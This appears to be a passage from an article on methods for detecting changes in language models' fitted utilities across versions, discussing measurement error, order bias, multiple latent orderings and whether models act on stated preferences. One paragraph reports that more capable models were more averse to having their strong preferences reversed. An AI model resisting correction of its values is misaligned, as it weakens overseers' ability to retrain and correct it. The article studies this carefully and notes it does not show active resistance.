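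Differences in utility are also hard to measure when a model answers very consistently. If it chooses A over B in all 20 answers, the difference could be 1.1 times the noise or 100 times. Comparisons with other outcomes may narrow this range, but if the model's answers to each comparison never vary, the developer needs to offer it gambles to measure the differences.

### Refitting one version to find the measurement error

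Two fits of the same model will differ, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the true probability is 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Wording and format add further variation. Before comparing the January and June versions, a developer should therefore refit the January version several times with reworded questions and reordered options.

Suppose four such refits give B rescaled utilities of 0.52, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.67. A June value of 0.36 would then be evidence of change, but 0.64 would not. If the developer searches 500 outcomes for the one that moved most, they should compare its movement with the largest movement of any outcome between two January refits, since some outcomes will move a long way by chance. The developer should also use the same set of wordings for both versions.

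Mazeika and colleagues ran many of the necessary refits. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels and inserted long records of software work before the question. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these conditions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found larger effects of format in *Randomness, Not Representation*, when they gave five models survey questions about values. Reversing the list of answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. These results don't directly contradict the strong correlations, because the responses were ratings rather than fitted utilities, and a method that averages many comparisons can be stable even if single answers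 are not.

**Order effects.** Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that some answers depended more on the order of the options than on their content. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that a model forced to choose shows indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o picked option A in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turned the $3,000 case into a 50–50 preference and improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

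The reply is convincing for options that a model finds about equally good. But a model may also favour a letter when it prefers one of the options, and averaging doesn't fully correct for that. Suppose a model always answers A to 20% of questions, regardless of their content. After averaging, a true gap of 2 looks like 1.18 (41% smaller), while a gap of 0.4 looks like 0.32 (21% smaller). Because the gaps shrink by different proportions, no rescaling can undo the distortion. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated models' willingness to pay and still found order bias in all the models for which it could fit utilities. For smaller models, the bias was too strong for a fit.

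One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o's choices imply trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries, using scales both with and without a neutral midpoint. With the midpoint, the model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Without it, the model favoured some countries over others, as in *Utility Engineering*.

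Khan and colleagues conclude that the way a model is asked largely creates its preference. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny valuing lives unequally when asked outright, and they treat its forced choices as evidence of hidden values. Both results could hold for the same model if it has a slight leaning that it acts on only when it can't abstain. A developer should fit forced choices separately from choices that allow abstaining, because an update could change how readily a model abstains without affecting its forced choices.

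Exchange rates between lives in different countries don't depend on the zero point or unit of utility, so they are suitable for comparing versions. However, they magnify errors in the fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N lives in each country with a curve a · ln(N) + b. If a is 0.3 for two countries, an error of 0.2 in one country's b almost doubles or halves the exchange rate between them.

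**Changes in belief.** Refitting the January version can't reveal errors caused by differences in belief between versions. The questions describe each outcome as an observation about the world, so the fitted utility resembles Jeffrey's desirability, which depends on beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure, though they report little distortion from this in practice. But a version with more recent training data could have different utilities just because it knows more, so the questions should state the relevant background facts.

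In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask models for their probabilities as well as their decisions, then find the penalties for different errors that best explain the decisions. This can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values, provided the model's decisions follow the probabilities it states.

### Models with more than one ordering

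A random-utility model treats all inconsistency as noise around one set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven language models. Their four tasks, which included comparing jokes and choosing whom to sacrifice in a driving accident, had 50 items each.

They test for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than random variation would explain. Significant violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so fixing the format doesn't remove them.

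The condition assumes the same distribution of noise for every item. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows a different amount of noise for each outcome, so it can violate the condition with a single set of utilities. But it can't produce a true cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices. The language model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

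Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. Such mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings varied by task and model. For Gemma 4 31B, it was 1.0 for the accident dilemmas and 3.1 for jokes. The highest estimates, close to five, are less reliable because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

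The results are compatible with the 92.0% accuracy for GPT-4o, because accuracy measures only whether the fit predicts the more frequent choice. A mixture can produce one choice much more often than the other for most pairs.

If a model does mix orderings, an update can change its fitted utilities without changing any ordering. Suppose one ordering puts A above B and the other puts B above A, and the model uses the first for 70% of its answers in January and 30% in June. With the denominator set to 1, fitting one utility function to each month's answers gives a utility gap of 0.52 in favour of A in January and 0.52 in favour of B in June. The model would appear to have reversed its preference, although only the weights on the two orderings had changed. Whether this change in weights counts as a new objective depends on whether the objective is one of the orderings or the whole mixture.

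### Following utilities through training

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's utilities deliberately. For each question, they had Llama-3.3-70B answer as six citizens with profiles from US census data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose each option as often as this simulated assembly did. On held-out questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training and test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so the change carried over to new pairs of outcomes but may not extend to other kinds of behaviour.

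A developer could use a model altered in this way to check a comparison method. The method should find no change between two refits of the original model and a clear change after the training. If it can't detect a deliberate change, then finding no change after an ordinary update is little evidence that the model's utilities stayed the same.

Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, but comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of an update. *Value Drifts* measured the same models repeatedly during tuning but didn't fit utilities to choices between pairs of outcomes.

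Fitted utilities can also describe a model's attitude to changes in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later reverse. More capable models tended to be more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. The researchers note this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

### Whether models act on their fitted utilities

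If the fit is good, 1,000 numbers (a mean and a standard deviation for each of 500 outcomes) can summarize how a model would answer 124,750 questions. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a good fit also shows that models have value systems that may guide their actions. In larger models, a simple calculation on the network's internal activity predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These answers are still stated preferences, so they are limited evidence about what a model does while working on something else.

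Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested that directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models, with an average held-out accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

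| First prompt compared with second | Share of comparisons the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort, no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work, even when the gap in utility was large. A plea for effort did improve their work, so they could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. In a discussion of the result, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader questioned whether an essay competition makes the stakes real enough. The researchers replied that more explicit stakes could cue the model to behave as expected, and that others could try different tasks. They had not tested the most advanced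 models.

Preferences could affect behaviour in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a fitted utility function may predict which option a model recommends even if it doesn't predict how hard the model works.

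A fitted utility function may not predict decisions in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from standard questionnaires and from strategic games. Models appeared to care more about a partner's payoff and about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. A developer who compared one version's questionnaire answers with the next version's play could therefore find a large change of objective where there was none. Comparing both versions' questionnaire answers would avoid that error, but could miss an update that changed only how the model plays.
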